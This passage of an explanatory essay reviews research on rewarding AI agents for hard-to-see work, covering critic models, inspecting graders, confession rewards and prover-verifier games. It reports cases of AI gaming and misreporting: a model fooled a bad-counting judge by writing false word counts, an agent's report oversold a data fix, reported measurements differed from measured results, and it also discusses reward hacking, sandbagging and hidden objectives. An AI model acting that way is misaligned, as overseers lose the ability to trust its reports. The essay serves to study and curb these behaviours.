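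The learner in these tests knew the synthetic rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But real beliefs are hard to specify even roughly, because they differ from person to person and depend on which policies each rater thinks might have produced the log. Modelling beliefs about a few important features, as Lang and Forré do, may be more practical.

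This remedy also has difficulty with the date bug, because a rater who has never thought of a time-zone fault gives the repair no probability, so their ratings of the one-line reply contain no information about the repair's value. The remedy is still a proposal for language models. Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing cheap ratings with some expensive ones based on full observation, or letting raters ask the policy what it did.

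### Critics that point out flaws

A critic is a model that reads an answer and describes its flaws to the rater. If it read the code for the date bug, it could point out that the explaining assistant had left the fixed time-zone offset in place. The rater would then give the quiet assistant credit because its code no longer contained that fault.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that they failed to mention in their critiques.

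Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug, then used these bugs to train a critic called CriticGPT. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

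The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged.

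Critics can also pad their work with trivial complaints and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues found more of both in critiques that made more claims, though those critiques also caught more real bugs. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better ratings led to a better policy, because running RLHF with and without critics would have cost too much. They warn that critics could replace some human biases with new, more consistent ones.

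More recent studies suggest that raters rely too much on AI help when it includes a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On 280 claims the AI was unsure about, search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right, but made raters less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the fullest assistance lowered their accuracy.

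In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues found a similar problem across 3,957 questions related to AI safety. One form of assistance offered up to three possible answers with reasons, and the other split the question into parts and filled in most of them.

| Assistance | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers with reasons | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
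| Question split into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes, and correcting those mistakes is the main reason to have human raters. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop in corrections. These assistants also proposed answers instead of criticising them, so the results are only indirect evidence about critics. Still, they suggest that a critic should direct the rater to something checkable, such as the line with the fixed offset, and leave the verdict to the rater.

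### Graders that inspect the work

Several recent benchmarks check an agent's work instead of relying on its summary. *Claw-Eval* (2026) grades agents using a record of their actions, the logs of the services they contacted and the files they left behind. The AI judge in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, opens the delivered files and runs code to query them, because an image of a spreadsheet doesn't show its formulas.

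Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to engineering judgement in *sudo L7*. Experienced engineers wrote 60 programming tasks, each with a hidden rubric. An AI grader reads the full record of the agent's work, inspects and runs the code, and treats test results as evidence. An attempt fails if it misses any of the most serious criteria. More than half of those criteria concern something other than whether the code works.

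Some of these criteria reward restraint. In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and 267 tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and the rubric called for pointing that out and asking what the user needed. In another task, deploying a one-line typo fix could replace a piece of network equipment, and the rubric rewarded warning about that risk.

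Honest reporting can also count for more than additional work. Asked to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy, Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but failed because its report began "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known problems remained. Sonnet 5.5 described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added and what it could not fix. Grading this way discourages overselling, but the more useful repair can get the lower grade.

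Three AI graders the researchers considered agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of individual criteria, about as often as a second engineer did. But when all three graders agreed, the engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which may have inflated the figures. The published comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Sol, the grader the benchmark uses. When choosing the better of two attempts, the three graders agreed with the engineer on 14, 13 and 9 of 15 pairs.

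Graders can miss good work even when they have access to the code. In *sudo L7*, each task's author gives the graders notes that cite the relevant files and lines. A note about the fixed offset would make the quiet assistant's repair easy to find, whereas a grader without it might see only an unexplained change.

Heiner and colleagues used their grader only for evaluation, but others already train agents with rewards based on inspected outcomes. In *Agent World Model* (2026), an AI judge supported by code verifies the result of each task and sets the reward. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards that depend partly on the final state of a database or simulated environment. Such a reward could penalise an agent for deleting a record without being asked, if the check covers that record.

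*BIRD-RL* (2026), which trained a model to debug database queries, found that adding other proxy rewards to execution results could lead to reward hacking. Its final training stage therefore rewards only whether the submitted solution works. This gives no credit for impressive intermediate steps, but it can miss hidden qualities such as security. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, training on tests alone nearly eliminated secure database code.

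### Rewarding honest reports separately

A model has little reason to admit a shortcut if the admission lowers its score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a "confession" that listed what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that falsely claimed to have considered edge cases could therefore keep its reward for the claim and earn another for admitting that the claim was false.

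In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those without a violation. For example, if the model misbehaved half the time, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all of its failures.

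Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, training on the task reward favours cheating. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it cheated. If the judge would believe a false denial half the time, confessing earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

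The argument is weaker when a judge cannot check a denial. If the judge accepts 95% of reports that nothing went wrong, an honest confession has to succeed more than 95% of the time to be the better choice.

Further tests produced mostly encouraging results. Barak and colleagues found that training made a model more likely to list its misbehaviour as a failure instead of only expressing doubt. Results seemed to get worse on one evaluation, which tested deliberate underperformance, but most of those cases were borderline because the model admitted that it gave wrong answers but did not admit why. In *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), models trained to admit factual errors also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned.

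Confessions expose bad behaviour without preventing it, as OpenAI acknowledges. They do not change the reward for the main answer, so any incentive for visible help remains. If a developer used confessions to lower that reward, the model would have a reason to stop confessing. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, and they are designed to find failures rather than unseen help. The quiet assistant might mention the time-zone change as a difficult judgement, but it would be rewarded for reporting the change honestly, not for making the repair.

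### Work that people can check

Visible help is valuable when it lets someone check the work or learn from it. In Kirchner and Chen's experiment on school maths problems, the model rewarded only for correct answers wrote longer solutions that worked through the same question in several ways. These solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions.

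The researchers' remedy was a prover-verifier game, in which a large model is rewarded for solutions that convince a smaller one. The solutions must be correct when the large model plays a "helpful" role and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. The smaller model trains on both kinds, which makes it harder to fool in the next round. By the end, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and many more of the answers were correct than before.

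The model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct, a loss of accuracy known as the legibility tax. The researchers also attacked their verifiers by rewarding a model solely for being convincing. When the attacks succeeded, the model's accuracy fell below 20%.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. One learns to solve the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A model trained with a version of the original game reached only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it could not reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score.

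The study did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Its method also requires the rewriter to keep the solver's answer but does not require it to keep the solver's reasoning. That may be enough for a maths problem, where the written argument can stand on its own, but it would not be enough for an agent's report, which has to describe what the agent did.

### Which quiet benefits to report

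If models mentioned their invisible work, more graders could credit it, but readers would have to spend time reading about it. One sentence about the time-zone change would be worth the employee's time. An assistant that checked forty figures and found no errors also needs only one sentence to say so, and a separate line for each figure would be overjustification.

Graders and users don't need the same report. A grader can examine the changed code and the record of the agent's actions while the user reads a short message. When benefits appear later, hindsight feedback can provide evidence that isn't obvious from the message or the code.

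Announcements also give models something new to exaggerate. Suppose a grader gives $b$ points for a claimed repair, but withholds them and subtracts $c$ points if a check shows that the claim is false. If the grader checks a random fraction $q$ of claims and every check is accurate, a false claim earns an average of

$$(1-q)\,b - q\,c.$$

Suppose the grader checks a random fraction $q$ of claims, and a false claim earns a reward of $b$ if it goes unchecked and a penalty of $c$ if it is caught. Making false claims then lowers the model's average reward once $q$ exceeds $b/(b+c)$. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 4, the grader has to check more than 20% of claims, or more than 40% if each check catches only half of the false ones. These figures illustrate a proposal, since none of the studies here trained a model with random checks on its reports of work the grader wouldn't otherwise see.

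*GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, instructs an AI reviewer to rerun every reported measurement, because reports had differed from the measured results more than once. Such checks are easier when claims are specific. For example, a reviewer can test the claim that orders placed just after midnight in July now have the right date, but has no simple way to test "considered edge cases".

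Checking that a claim is true does not show that the work was worth doing. If every confirmed repair earns points, a model can earn points by rewriting harmless code and truthfully reporting the change. So the reviewer also has to ask what would have gone wrong without the change.
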